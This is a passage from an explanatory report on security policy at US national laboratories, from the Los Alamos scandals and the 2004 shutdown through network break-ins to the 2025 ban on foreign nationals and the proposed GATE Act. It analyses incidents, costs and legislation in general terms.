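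This was the panel's main structural recommendation, but it did not produce the simple chain of command the panel wanted. By September 2000, security at Los Alamos involved at least five offices at department headquarters, several parts of the new NNSA, the department's regional offices, the University of California and the laboratory's own management. Richardson had also appointed a retired general as "security czar", with power over policy and budgets but no place in the chain of command.

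### The hard drives behind the photocopier

The disappearance of two hard drives from a vault at Los Alamos soon tested the new arrangements. The laboratory kept the drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, for the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which finds and disables nuclear devices. Staff noticed on May 7, 2000 that the drives were missing. The rules gave them eight hours to report the loss, but senior managers didn't learn of it until June 1. Some employees argued that the drives shouldn't count as missing until somebody had checked whether another laboratory had borrowed them for an exercise.

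On June 16 the drives turned up behind a photocopier in the weapons design division, in an area that investigators had already searched twice. Howard Baker, a former Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, reviewed the incident for Richardson. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), they could not say how the drives got there or who had handled them, but they thought the drives had been unaccounted for at least six weeks and quite possibly for five months. Rudman said he was not surprised by the loss and that the department had done little to follow his panel's advice, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

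Baker and Hamilton worried that there were so many rules that staff found them confusing. Some employees could not run programs they needed for their work, because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks and the new rules did not allow for that. Responsibility for security was also unclear. The University of California's contract made it responsible, but a former chairman of its advisory committee on the laboratories told Baker and Hamilton that he had not known this.

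They were most worried about the effect on the staff. FBI agents had put crime-scene tape around offices, and some scientists had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers. Employees said they had reported small lapses at officials' encouragement, and were then punished when the number of reports rose. One said of the officials who oversaw security, "A year ago they were partners. Now they are policemen."

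This kind of fear can weaken security directly. A scientist who misplaces a disk and expects a reprimand will probably tell someone that day. If the scientist expects a criminal investigation, there is a reason to keep quiet and keep looking, and a real theft could go unnoticed for longer. Baker and Hamilton therefore wanted the department to end its "zero tolerance" policy, though they still wanted actual crimes prosecuted. The department later took a similar view of contractors, which can avoid a fine by promptly reporting their own violations.

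Their evidence was limited because the employee comments came from two group discussions in August 2000 with the people most directly affected, members of the weapons design division and the emergency team. A fire had also struck Los Alamos that year. Morale elsewhere in the laboratory may have been better, but the long delay in reporting the missing drives shows that staff were not following existing rules.

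### Who stayed away?

There is little solid data on how many scientists left or declined to come. In September 2000 Jim Danneskiold, a spokesman for Los Alamos, told The Christian Science Monitor that neither the number nor the quality of applicants had fallen overall. But more people were turning down jobs, and the number of Asians and Asian Americans accepting the most sought-after positions had "virtually dried up".

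That is the most specific evidence of harm to recruitment, but it is one official's description, without figures, and the laboratory had an interest at the time in persuading Washington to relax the restrictions. It does fit the timing of the Lee case. Asian American scientists had watched prosecutors hold a colleague in solitary confinement and then drop nearly all the charges. Some of those affected were American citizens, whom the suspension of foreign visits did not cover.

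It is harder to tell whether the way security was handled caused resignations. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the laboratory had lost half its computing scientists in three years because of an emphasis on punishment. The *Monitor* also reported that many people had left the main computer science group, but attributed this to better-paid jobs in private industry. Internet companies were hiring heavily at the time, so many of these people might have left anyway.

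At the department's unclassified laboratories, foreign students rose from 16% to 19% of total staff between 1996 and 2000. The scandals apparently did not drive foreigners away from open science immediately, although most of that period came before the crackdown, and students who had already started a doctorate could not easily leave.

### The Hamre commission

In October 2000 Richardson asked for a broader review, covering the open laboratories as well as the weapons laboratories. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, chaired the 19-member Commission on Science and Security, which included scientists and two former CIA directors. In May 2002 the commission told Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, that the department's policies "risk undermining its security and compromising its science and technology programs".

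The finding carries some weight because the members included people who had spent their careers protecting secrets. But it was a warning about risk, not a measurement of research or secrets already lost.

Hamre wrote in *Science and Security at Risk*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the harm began when officials who feared criticism hurriedly issued rules and applied them to the whole department. Laboratories with no classified work had to follow measures meant for Los Alamos. Scientists came to think security staff cared more about proving compliance than protecting secrets, while security staff concluded that scientists could not be trusted without detailed instructions. As a result, the two groups helped each other less, even though scientists know which facts matter and security officers know who is trying to get them.

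Hamre compared the department's secret work to small islands in an ocean of open research. Trying to guard the whole ocean leaves the islands badly guarded. The commission singled out "sensitive unclassified information", a category that had no usable definition and for which laboratories had invented their own labels. Laboratory staff were also limiting their work with foreigners because they could not tell which conversations might count as deemed exports.

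The commission thought the 1999 reorganization had made at least one thing worse. The department and NNSA now had separate counterintelligence programs, each with its own chief, so a clue about a spy might not reach the person who needed it. The commission recommended putting one person in charge of counterintelligence, and wanted each laboratory director to take responsibility for both science and security. It also wanted better technology for controlling access, higher priority for cybersecurity and a "zero tolerance" policy that left room for judgment.

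### Which recommendations were adopted?

The department said it had "begun to implement" 39 of the Hamre commission's 45 recommendations, according to AIP's *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs* (2002). They included managing security in a more unified way, coordinating science with counterintelligence, and planning budgets over several years. The department had let earlier reforms lapse, so starting these did not mean it would finish them. Witkowsky, who had been the commission's director, wrote in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that it was too early to measure any results.

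The other reviews had mixed success:

- Congress created the semi-autonomous agency that the Rudman panel had proposed.
- Richardson ordered tighter control of vaults and the encryption of some storage devices soon after the hard drives turned up, and Baker and Hamilton supported similar measures.
- The 1999 academies committee wanted the department to rely on classification and export controls instead of adding new categories. The department has since done the opposite, with a risk matrix for emerging fields that export controls don't cover.

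The idea of matching protection to risk has lasted longest. The academies and the Hamre commission recommended it, and in August 2026 the department made it the basis of its new general security order.

### The 2004 shutdown

In July 2004 Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. At about the same time, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures and tried to cover up what happened in both cases. On July 16 the director, Peter Nanos, suspended all work except activities he considered critical.

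Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and ranked them by risk. Almost all of the 341 low-risk activities, such as office work and unclassified computing, had resumed by mid-August. Most of the 25 moderately hazardous ones resumed between late August and November. Most of the last 18, which involved nuclear materials, classified disks or similar risks, resumed between October and February 2005. Some explosive tests continued throughout under special supervision that lasted until May.

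Meanwhile, investigators established that the disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes in the records for disks they expected to make but never made. CBS News reported that a separate FBI investigation reached the same conclusion. Mason's *‘Missing’ top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed* quoted an Energy Department memorandum stating that "no compromise of classified material has occurred".

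Without a false inventory record, the laboratory might have worked out within days what had happened to the disks. Two employees had signed an inventory sheet showing that the disks were present, although nobody had taken an inventory, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*. The laboratory fired them. Their false record made a clerical mistake look like a theft. It also revealed that Los Alamos could not tell a stolen disk from one that had never been made.

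### What did the shutdown cost?

Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, and NNSA estimated that it cost no more than $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) found that neither figure was accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its employees spent on the shutdown.

| | Los Alamos estimate | NNSA upper limit |
|---|---|---|
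| Labor on research programs | $74 million | $196 million |
| Support and administration | $23 million | $154 million |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | $24 million | $20 million |
| Total | $121 million | $370 million |

Much of the gap came from how Los Alamos and NNSA treated partly reopened units. GAO gave the example of a unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spent 40% of their time on low-risk work. Once that work resumed, Los Alamos counted only the remaining $6,000 a day as a cost of the shutdown, while NNSA counted the full $10,000 until everything in the unit had restarted. Los Alamos also left out the cost of administrators who had returned to work but were supporting teams that had not. Including that cost would have raised its estimate to about $155 million.

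The shutdown was also about safety, so even an exact total would not measure the cost of tighter security alone. Scientists who could not run experiments used some of the time to write papers, plan future work and clear a backlog of smaller tasks. But neither estimate included the later cost of fixing problems the reviews uncovered or catching up on delayed projects.

The delays affected nuclear weapons refurbishment most, because it relied on high-risk facilities that stayed closed longest. Only one major delivery date changed, and managers said almost all programs had caught up by the end of fiscal 2005. The programs caught up partly by leaving scientists less time to analyze tests or repeat them if something went wrong. The shutdown also delayed some security work, the processing of radioactive sources recovered from hospitals and businesses.

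The government paid nearly all of the cost of the shutdown. NNSA cut the University of California's fee for the year from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million (NNSA, 2005), a loss equal to 2% to 5% of the shutdown's estimated cost.

### What did it achieve?

Teams at Los Alamos found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, 430 of them serious enough to fix before work restarted. The laboratory also put its classified disks and removable drives into 20 central libraries, where specialists counted them every day. That should have made a theft or a false inventory much harder to hide.

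After some of these items were reported missing in late 2003, Los Alamos cut their number from more than 80,000 to about 35,000 by moving information to secure networks and destroying the disks. The number then fell to about 20,000 during the shutdown. Three-quarters of the total reduction thus happened without closing the laboratory. Los Alamos might have achieved the rest in the same way, though perhaps more slowly.

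The tighter controls also did not prevent the loss of classified files that police found in a mobile home in 2006. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) called this the latest in a series of high-profile incidents over almost a decade. Counting the existing disks every day would not have caught the employee who copied the files.

A later National Academies committee was more positive, saying that security and safety at the weapons laboratories had improved so much that they no longer needed special attention, Lab Manager reported. It was now worried about the laboratories' relationship with NNSA, whose headquarters had in one case tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgment about how to do a technical task. The committee wanted NNSA to reduce the laboratories' paperwork and rebuild trust with their managers, much as Baker and Hamilton had urged in 2000.

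## Did openness, foreign visitors or contractor management cause the network break-ins?

The crackdown of 1999 to 2004 dealt mostly with people and disks, but intruders were also reaching laboratory computers over the network, and have continued to. One way to test whether openness, foreign visitors or contractor management caused these break-ins is to ask whether each would still have happened at a laboratory with no outside users, an all-American staff and federal managers.

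Most of the known break-ins probably would have happened without openness, foreign visitors or contractor management. The main exception is the 2004 password theft, in which an intruder used scientists' stolen passwords to move between supercomputing centers. Contractor management may also have played a part in the 2011 break-in at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

| Case | Way in | What intruders reached | Role of open access, foreign visitors or contractors | What happened afterwards |
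|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley, 1986 | Flaw in a mail program | An unclassified computer, then military networks | Open access probably helped | Flaw repaired |
| Moonlight Maze, 1996–98 | Few details public | Energy and Defense Department systems, contractors, universities | Unknown | Pentagon staff changed passwords |
| Supercomputing centers, 2004 | Passwords stolen from scientists at other institutions | Thousands of systems, including eight San Diego machines under full control | Open access was central | Faster repairs, stronger login for administrators |
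| Oak Ridge, 2007 | Fake emails with attachments | Possibly personal data on visitors from 1990 to 2004 | None known; visitors were the victims | About 12,000 people notified |
| Oak Ridge, 2011 | Fake email about staff benefits | Several internal systems | Possibly the contractor, since one employee had wide privileges | 16 days offline, systems rebuilt |
| Pacific Northwest, 2011 | Flaw in a public web server, plus a second attack | Internal network | Possibly the contractor, which was attacked the same day | At least 10 days offline |
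| Jefferson, 2011 | Not public | Not public | Unknown | Taken offline, systems rebuilt |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Flaw in Microsoft software | A few systems at NNSA and elsewhere in the department | None known | Systems restored |

No break-in at a national laboratory in 2026 seems to have become public.

### Passwords that worked in many places

By March 2004 an intruder was exploiting the fact that many supercomputer users have accounts at several centers. eWeek's *Supercomputing Hacks Tread Familiar Path* listed Stanford, the San Diego Supercomputer Center and parts of TeraGrid, a network of supercomputing centers, among the victims. The same wave of attacks hit centers that the Energy Department funds, although the San Diego center is not a national laboratory. A news report reproduced in Nixon's *Our Current Threat Environment* (2013) put the total at thousands of computer systems and mentioned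 a 16-year-old suspect in Sweden.

Singer's *Tempting Fate* gives an unusually frank account of the break-ins at San Diego, where he worked on security. The intruder would take over a computer at another institution and replace its SSH program, which scientists use to log in to distant machines, with a version that recorded passwords. When a scientist connected from there to San Diego, the intruder could use the recorded password to log in as that scientist. He then looked for an unpatched flaw that would give him full control of the San Diego machine.

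Singer's center in San Diego had no firewall, but he argued that one wouldn't have helped because it would have had to let the scientists' own logins through. Marcus Ranum, a fellow security expert, responded to this explanation with "transitive trust, gets 'em every time". The center trusted its users, who in turn trusted computers it couldn't inspect.

An organization whose staff log in only from its own laptops would have been much harder to attack in this way. But the presence of outside users does more to explain how the intruder got in than how much access he gained afterward. San Diego's staff had installed patches on some machines without restarting them, so the patches had not taken effect. They had also wrongly assumed that a new file server was immune to an old attack, which the intruder used to erase some users' files. Singer thought the intruder probably could not have taken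 control of the machines if they had been fully patched and restarted.

Sharing a machine can also delay updates. Davenport, in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, wrote that clearing a supercomputer of running jobs before an update can take a week or more. He had helped manage the response to a 2020 attack on British machines, and found that heavy users and their students still had accounts on as many machines as they could get. According to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), the 2020 attacks forced centers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain offline and seriously disrupted COVID-19 research.

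Openness was also partly to blame in the Berkeley case of 1986. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the laboratory, was looking into a 75-cent error in the accounts for computer time when he discovered an unauthorized user. The user was Markus Hess, a West German who, with two associates, was selling what he found on American networks to the KGB. The laboratory's connections made it useful for reaching other computers. But Hess also broke into many military computers, whose owners had no mission to serve outside scientists.

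### Fake emails and faulty software

Both break-ins at Oak Ridge began with email. CBS News' *Phishing At Top Lab Lands A Big One* reports that about 1,100 fake messages entered the network in 2007 and that employees opened the attachments in 11 cases. The hackers may have copied the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of people who visited the laboratory over 14 years, but they did not reach its supercomputer.

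In April 2011 about 500 employees received a message that looked like an announcement about their benefits. About a tenth of them clicked on the link, according to *Protecting Accelerator Control Systems in the Face of Sophisticated Cyber Attacks* by Hartman, a member of the laboratory's staff. One of them had privileges on other computers, which let the malicious program spread. Carr (2011) reported in *Three U.S. National Labs Attacked on July 1* that the attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's web browser that was not yet publicly known, so prompt updates would probably not have stopped them.

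Better training offers limited protection against such attacks, because only one recipient has to fall for the message. If each of *n* recipients has a chance *q* of falling for it, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 500 recipients and a 1% click rate, as in 2007, that chance is over 99%. To reduce it to 50%, the laboratory would have to lower the click rate to about 1 in 720. The same calculation applies to a closed organization if its staff receive email from outside.

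Openness may still make deception a little easier, because scientists expect messages from strangers. One of the 2007 emails announced a scientific conference. But another pretended to be about a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, and staff at almost any employer might open an email about benefits.

The July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, are a better test because hackers used the same software flaw against very different organizations. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) reported that the hackers had breached NNSA, apparently without taking any sensitive or classified information. Salem's *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (2025) reported that hundreds of organizations were affected and that Microsoft had named three Chinese groups.

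The hackers also tried to get into SharePoint servers at Fermilab, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lab Once Key to God Particle Research Hit by SharePoint Hack* (2025). So a federal agency in charge of nuclear weapons and a contractor-run particle physics laboratory were targets of the same hackers at the same time. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *US Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, the department said that few of its systems were affected because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud service. If that is right, the choice of software mattered more than who ran the site or who visited it.

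An espionage campaign in 2020 had a similarly wide reach. Security Magazine's *Hackers accessed systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration* reported suspicious activity at Sandia and Los Alamos, but also at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, NNSA's transport office and one of the department's field offices.

Two agencies far more closed than any science laboratory had break-ins in 2026. Hackers got into networks that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, according to *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In November, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a breach of an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. Closing an organization to outsiders evidently doesn't make it safe, though it might make break-ins rarer.

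### Did contractors neglect their networks?

The main evidence against the contractors is poor maintenance. *The Department's Unclassified Cyber Security Program* (2011), by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, covered 25 locations, including headquarters. Of 6,512 desktop computers tested, 46% lacked security patches that had been available for more than three months. At one site, only 35 of 1,980 users had completed the annual computer security refresher course.

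Officials at one site told the inspectors that they didn't have to follow guidance from the White House budget office because it was not in their contract. This is the most direct evidence that contractor management weakened network security, since a federal office could not have given that excuse. The inspectors had also found in 2008 that sites could choose whether to let the department's intrusion-analysis groups monitor their networks. The department had as many as eight of these groups, and their work overlapped.

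But the inspectors did not try to determine whether intruders had used the weaknesses they found in 2011. Headquarters had some of the same faults. Security Affairs' *Department of Energy hacked 159 times between 2010 and 2014* reports that intruders penetrated 14 servers and 20 workstations there in early 2013, exposing personal information about hundreds of employees. *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cyber Security Program* (2013), from the department's Office of Inspector General, noted that a recent attacker had used a known flaw, a problem that prompt repairs are meant to prevent.

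Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds* reported that a presidential advisory panel found in 1999 that the department itself had taken 31 months to write and approve a network security plan. Such delays were familiar to Allen Thomson, a former CIA analyst. In Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security*, he recalled that the CIA had taken about a year to remove highly classified documents from a system with general access.

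Carr reported that a July 1, 2011 attack on Battelle, the contractor that ran Pacific Northwest, also affected the laboratory's network. If the intruders crossed from one network to the other, contractor management gave them a route that a federally run laboratory would not have had.

However, the laboratory's chief information officer described two attacks, one of which used a flaw in a public web server, according to Dark Reading's *7 Lessons*. Nearly every organization has such a server. Jefferson Lab, which Battelle did not run, also had a break-in in 2011. A connection between Battelle and Pacific Northwest could therefore explain only part of what happened that year.

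### Foreign visitors and foreign hackers

No public account of these break-ins describes a role for a foreign visitor. Hess worked from West Germany, and the suspects in Moonlight Maze were in Russia. Newsweek's *'We're In The Middle Of A Cyerwar'* named the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the technology reporter Chalmers noted that the attacks occurred only during Moscow business hours. The laboratories were not the only targets and may not have been the first. An FBI file (1998) shows that investigators originally named the case after an attack on the Air Force Institute of Technology.

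Foreign researchers had opportunities to break in. The 1999 panel found that people living in sensitive countries could dial in to laboratory networks without anyone monitoring them. Nobody has published evidence that an intruder used these connections, but without monitoring, an intrusion might have left no evidence.

A list of break-ins is also a poor way to look for dishonest visitors. A researcher who uses a valid account to copy files for a foreign government doesn't break in, and Wen Ho Lee didn't either when he moved weapons codes to an unclassified system. The record suggests that hackers didn't need visitors' help, but it contains much less evidence about what visitors may have taken themselves.

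A nationality rule wouldn't have stopped the 2004 intruder either, because he could use an American professor's password as easily as a foreign student's.

### What does it cost to disconnect a laboratory?

Oak Ridge discovered the 2011 intrusion four days after the fake email arrived. Staff watched the intruders for a few days to learn what they were doing, then disconnected the laboratory from the internet on April 15 to stop data from leaving. The laboratory stayed offline until May 1, and email was restricted for more than a month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* puts the loss at about a gigabyte and lists China as the suspected sponsor.

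Pacific Northwest disconnected from the internet on July 1. Softpedia's *Two National Labs Hit by Cyber Attacks* reported that the laboratory also cut off email and shut down its wireless network. Internal email came back within days, but on July 11 the laboratory still had no internet connection and no date for restoring remote services, according to Route Fifty's *Energy lab still offline in wake of July 1 attack* (2011). Jefferson also disconnected, but the length of its outage is less clear.

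Oak Ridge's neutron source, a user facility where researchers study materials, ran normally while the laboratory was offline. Staff had isolated the network that controls its accelerator soon after they found the intrusion. But experts could no longer log in from elsewhere to diagnose faults, and the remote monitoring tools stopped working.

For a few weeks, Hartman wrote, this was mostly an inconvenience. Over a longer period, the facility would need some remote access to run reliably and recover quickly from breakdowns. Isolation also created a new risk, because staff had more reason to carry data in and out on memory sticks, which can introduce malicious software.

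A supercomputer depends on outside connections much more than a neutron source does. Programs already in the queue can still run, but remote users can't submit new ones or collect their results. Sixteen days is about 4% of a one-year award of computing time. Some users could make up the time later, but a student with a thesis deadline might not be able to.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General estimated that attacks at three sites had cost the department over $2 million, but did not break the figure down. There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of the lost research, which could easily be more than that. Oak Ridge had about 4,200 employees in 2007. If each lost one hour of work, worth $100, on each of the 11 working days offline, the laboratory would have lost about $4.6 million. The hour and the $100 are guesses, and the total excludes remote users of the laboratory's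 machines.

### What the laboratories kept

Disconnection was an emergency measure, and the more lasting changes made remote access harder to abuse. Separate networks had already helped at Oak Ridge, where groups that had them suffered less disruption than those on the main network. The accelerator's controls connected to the rest of the laboratory through a single firewall, so staff could cut them off quickly. Hartman recommended letting most people view the controls but not change anything, and making full access inconvenient for the few experts who need it.

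Administrators had to use stronger login before ordinary users did. After the 2004 attack, San Diego required a second proof of identity from the administrators of its most important machines, but Singer thought that the equipment and support would cost too much for several thousand scientists. The large Energy Department centers now require it of most users. Stronger login may have helped protect the labs in 2022. Newsday reported that a Russian group made fake login pages aimed at Brookhaven, Argonne and Livermore that year, and that the department found no evidence that the group had obtained any information.

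San Diego had also been taking about a month to install patches. It shortened that time and began to prioritize restarts over keeping machines available, so users had to accept more interruptions.

Outside monitoring has been harder to organize. A department order in May 2011 required continuous monitoring of risks. A later audit, reported by SecurityWeek, still found that several groups offered similar help after break-ins and that sites did not always report incidents. Intruders who attack several laboratories are easier to recognize if one group can compare what is happening at each, which requires the laboratories to report it.

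### How much can the public record show?

The public record shows that break-ins can happen without outside users, foreign visitors or contractors, but not how much each of these raises the risk. Measuring that would require comparing similar organizations, with reliable figures for the attacks on each and the damage done.

The best available count covers 2010 to 2014, when the department recorded 159 successful intrusions. Nextgov's *Hackers Entered Energy Department Computers More than 150 Times* (2015) reported 90 at the Office of Science and 19 at NNSA. The Office of Science's total averages nine for each of its ten laboratories. NNSA's three weapons laboratories are much larger, but they would average only about six each even if all of NNSA's intrusions had happened there.

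One would expect this difference if openness increased the risk. But an intrusion could be anything from a minor infection to the theft of an important database. The attackers gained administrator privileges in 53 of the 159 cases, and the government blacked out the details of what they did. The count also depends on how carefully each laboratory looks for intrusions.

The government also keeps its damage assessments secret. Officials would not say whether the intruders had taken sensitive information about nuclear weapons or the power grid, or whether foreign governments were behind the attacks. One serious theft from a weapons laboratory could matter more than all 90 intrusions at the Office of Science.

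The most skilled intruders are probably the least likely to be counted. In 2011 the security company McAfee obtained records from a computer that hackers had used to control their attacks. The records showed that the hackers had been inside the network of an Energy Department laboratory, which McAfee did not name, for at least three months from July 2006. The break-in became public through these records, five years after it began.

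## Should nationals of rival countries be barred from every laboratory?

The record of network break-ins contains little about what people with valid badges and passwords may have taken. Congress has nonetheless barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from much of the three weapons laboratories since April 2025. Some members now want to bar them from all 17 national laboratories, including those that do almost no secret work.

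### What does the 2025 law forbid?

Congress put the ban in the defense act for fiscal 2025, and it took effect on April 15, 2025. The text, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors*, bars the energy secretary and the head of NNSA from admitting a "citizen or agent" of the four covered countries to non-public areas. An agent doesn't have to be a citizen, so a Brazilian who worked for Russian intelligence would presumably count. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Unlike the department's own order on foreign access, the ban doesn't take place of birth into account.

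The ban covers any facility, or part of one, that directly supports NNSA's mission and is at a weapons laboratory, a nuclear weapons plant or a site that works on naval reactors. The secretary may still admit anyone to a part of the site that has no direct connection with NNSA's work or money. In principle, Los Alamos could keep a Chinese astronomer in a building that another agency pays for. But the laboratory would have to be sure where NNSA's work ends, and a cautious contractor may find it simpler to exclude the astronomer from the whole site.

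Two smaller exemptions cover inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and people who exchange information with the United States under treaties on nuclear proliferation or terrorism.

The secretary can waive the ban for an individual by certifying four things to Congress at least 30 days before the person enters:

- Admitting the person is in the national security interests of the United States.
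- The person will see no classified or restricted data.
- The department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risk.
- The background check found no previously unreported tie to the military or intelligence services of a covered country.

The first condition is the hardest for open science to meet. A Russian physicist might be the best person in the world to interpret a neutrino experiment, but it would be hard to call the visit a national security interest. The last condition requires honesty, so someone who disclosed past service in the Chinese army could in theory still get a waiver, while someone who hid it could not.

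The same section requires a background check before citizens of any other country on the sensitive countries list enter these areas. Congress added its opinion that a check should take no more than 15 days, but the department tells laboratories to allow 45.

### Did Congress widen the ban in December 2025?

Press accounts gave the impression that the defense act for fiscal 2026 barred nationals of rival countries from every laboratory. The Washington Times (2025) reported that new restrictions in the act would keep people from the four countries out of "Energy facilities except for public locations", including those who came as international nuclear inspectors.

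The text of the law supports neither claim. The act moved the ban within the federal code to section 6222 of title 10. According to the editorial notes that PolicyRisk reproduces, Congress otherwise only removed the headings of four paragraphs and realigned some margins in this section. The ban still applies only to NNSA's work, and inspectors are still exempt.

Some of the other measures the newspaper described as new may also have been old. For example, it listed lie detector tests in counterintelligence cases, which the department had been giving its scientists since the scandals of 1999. When Congress moves a whole body of law at once, decades-old rules appear in the bill as if they were new.

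### Neutrons at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, has applied the ban at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center (LANSCE), a user facility where outside researchers can use neutron beams to study materials and nuclei. In its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, the laboratory said it would withdraw access from citizens of the four countries who had approvals running past April 14, 2025. It exempted permanent residents and people with dual US citizenship.

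Los Alamos withdrew access to its computers as well as its buildings. The law refers only to admitting people to areas, which most readers would take to mean physical entry. The laboratory interpreted it, or chose to apply it, more broadly. There are good reasons to do so, since a person who can run an instrument or read its data from home has much of the access a visitor would have. But the ban then also affects people who never intended to come to New Mexico.

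A Chinese researcher can still join a team that applies for time on the neutron beam, as long as at least one member is from outside the four countries. The eligible members run the experiment and can presumably discuss the results with the excluded researcher afterward, and the whole team can publish together. So the ban mostly blocks hands-on work, where a visitor would pick up the unpublished know-how that worried Puglisi, the former counterintelligence officer. It does less to block access to findings that will soon be published. That seems a fairly reasonable restriction for a weapons laboratory, though it is hard on a doctoral student whose training depends on running the experiment in person.

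### The attempt to cover all 17

The weapons laboratory ban is the surviving part of a broader proposal. In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 17 to 0 for a provision that would have barred nationals of hostile countries from every national laboratory, with waivers where the benefits outweighed the risks. The provision was left out of that year's defense act. Senator Mike Lee told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in February 2025 that opposition from its previous chairman, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, had kept it out.

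The February 2025 hearing was partly an effort to revive the idea. Senator Tom Cotton, the new chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said that his colleagues had long warned laboratory directors that Congress would get control of the problem if they did not. Three weeks later he introduced the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or GATE Act, which would bar nationals of the four covered countries and of Cuba from all 17 laboratories. Lee, Susan Collins, John Barrasso and James Lankford, all Republicans, co-sponsored it.

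The GATE Act is stricter than the 2025 law. It covers access to a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology", so a Chinese astrophysicist who logs in to a supercomputer from abroad would lose the account. Its definition of an assignee seems wide enough to include foreign nationals on the laboratories' own staff. It would also take effect on the day it became law, so a researcher in the middle of an experiment would have to stop at once unless a waiver was ready. The weapons laboratories had almost four months to prepare for their ban.

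But its waiver is easier to justify. The secretary would consult the department's intelligence director and a senior FBI official, and certify that the benefits to the United States, which could include scientific benefits, outweigh the security and economic risks. The secretary would notify Congress within 30 days after issuing the waiver, rather than 30 days before the visit.

The bill went to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which Lee chairs. PolicySoup's summary, *GATE Act of 2025*, shows it still in committee. In June 2026 Cotton and Lee wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, urging him to restrict Chinese access himself. The news agency IANS, in *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), quoted their view that the numbers of Chinese nationals at the laboratories were "not small, nor are they incidental".

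That August, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina introduced the bill in the House. Kredo (2026) presented it as new legislation in *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026) has the same provisions as the Senate bill and the same year, 2025, in its title.

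A different House proposal has advanced further. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) says its intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would withhold national intelligence budget money from the laboratories unless they deny entry to people from countries of concern "such as Russia, China, and Iran". The committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 20, 2026 (BillTrack50, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The table compares the three approaches, using the committee's summary for the last one.

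| | 2025 law | GATE Act | House intelligence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | NNSA's work at weapons laboratories and some other sites | All 17 laboratories | Laboratories that want intelligence money |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four and Cuba | "Countries of concern" |
| Permanent residents | Exempt | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Remote access | Not mentioned, but Los Alamos withdrew it | Barred | Not mentioned |
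| Test for a waiver | National security interest, plus three other conditions | Benefits outweigh risks | Not mentioned |
| When Congress learns of a waiver | At least 30 days before entry | Within 30 days after the decision | Not mentioned |

A funding condition would affect the laboratories unevenly. A laboratory with large intelligence contracts would probably have to comply, while a particle physics laboratory with no such contracts could ignore the condition if the government applied it to each laboratory separately. Chinese researchers would then lose access first at the laboratories with the most secret work. That is arguably sensible, but their access would depend on who pays for a laboratory's projects rather than on what a visitor could learn there.

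The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which Cotton himself submitted on August 5, lists no laboratory ban in its section-by-section account of the bill. The committee instead asks Congress's auditors to examine how well the intelligence agencies help vet Chinese nationals who apply for student and research visas.

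CyberScoop notes that Congress tends to fold its annual intelligence bill into the defense act near the end of the year. The fiscal 2026 intelligence act, for example, became a division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported in mid-October that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill for fiscal 2027. A laboratory ban could still enter the final act through the House's intelligence bill. If it doesn't, the GATE Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

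### The case for a ban

China can legally require its citizens to hand over information to the state, so supporters of a ban think a visitor's own intentions are almost irrelevant. Senator James Risch of Idaho told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that a student or engineer might arrive with no bad purpose, but that the Communist Party debriefs students when they go home, and everything they learned becomes the party's. He also described threats against the families of people who try to stay in America.

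Puglisi agreed that Chinese nationals at the laboratories could face immense pressure. According to Lee, China had used legal threats against Puglisi's own research, even though she is an American working in the United States. A postdoctoral researcher with parents in Shanghai is far more exposed. Puglisi thought Americans did such people a disservice by not talking about this pressure.

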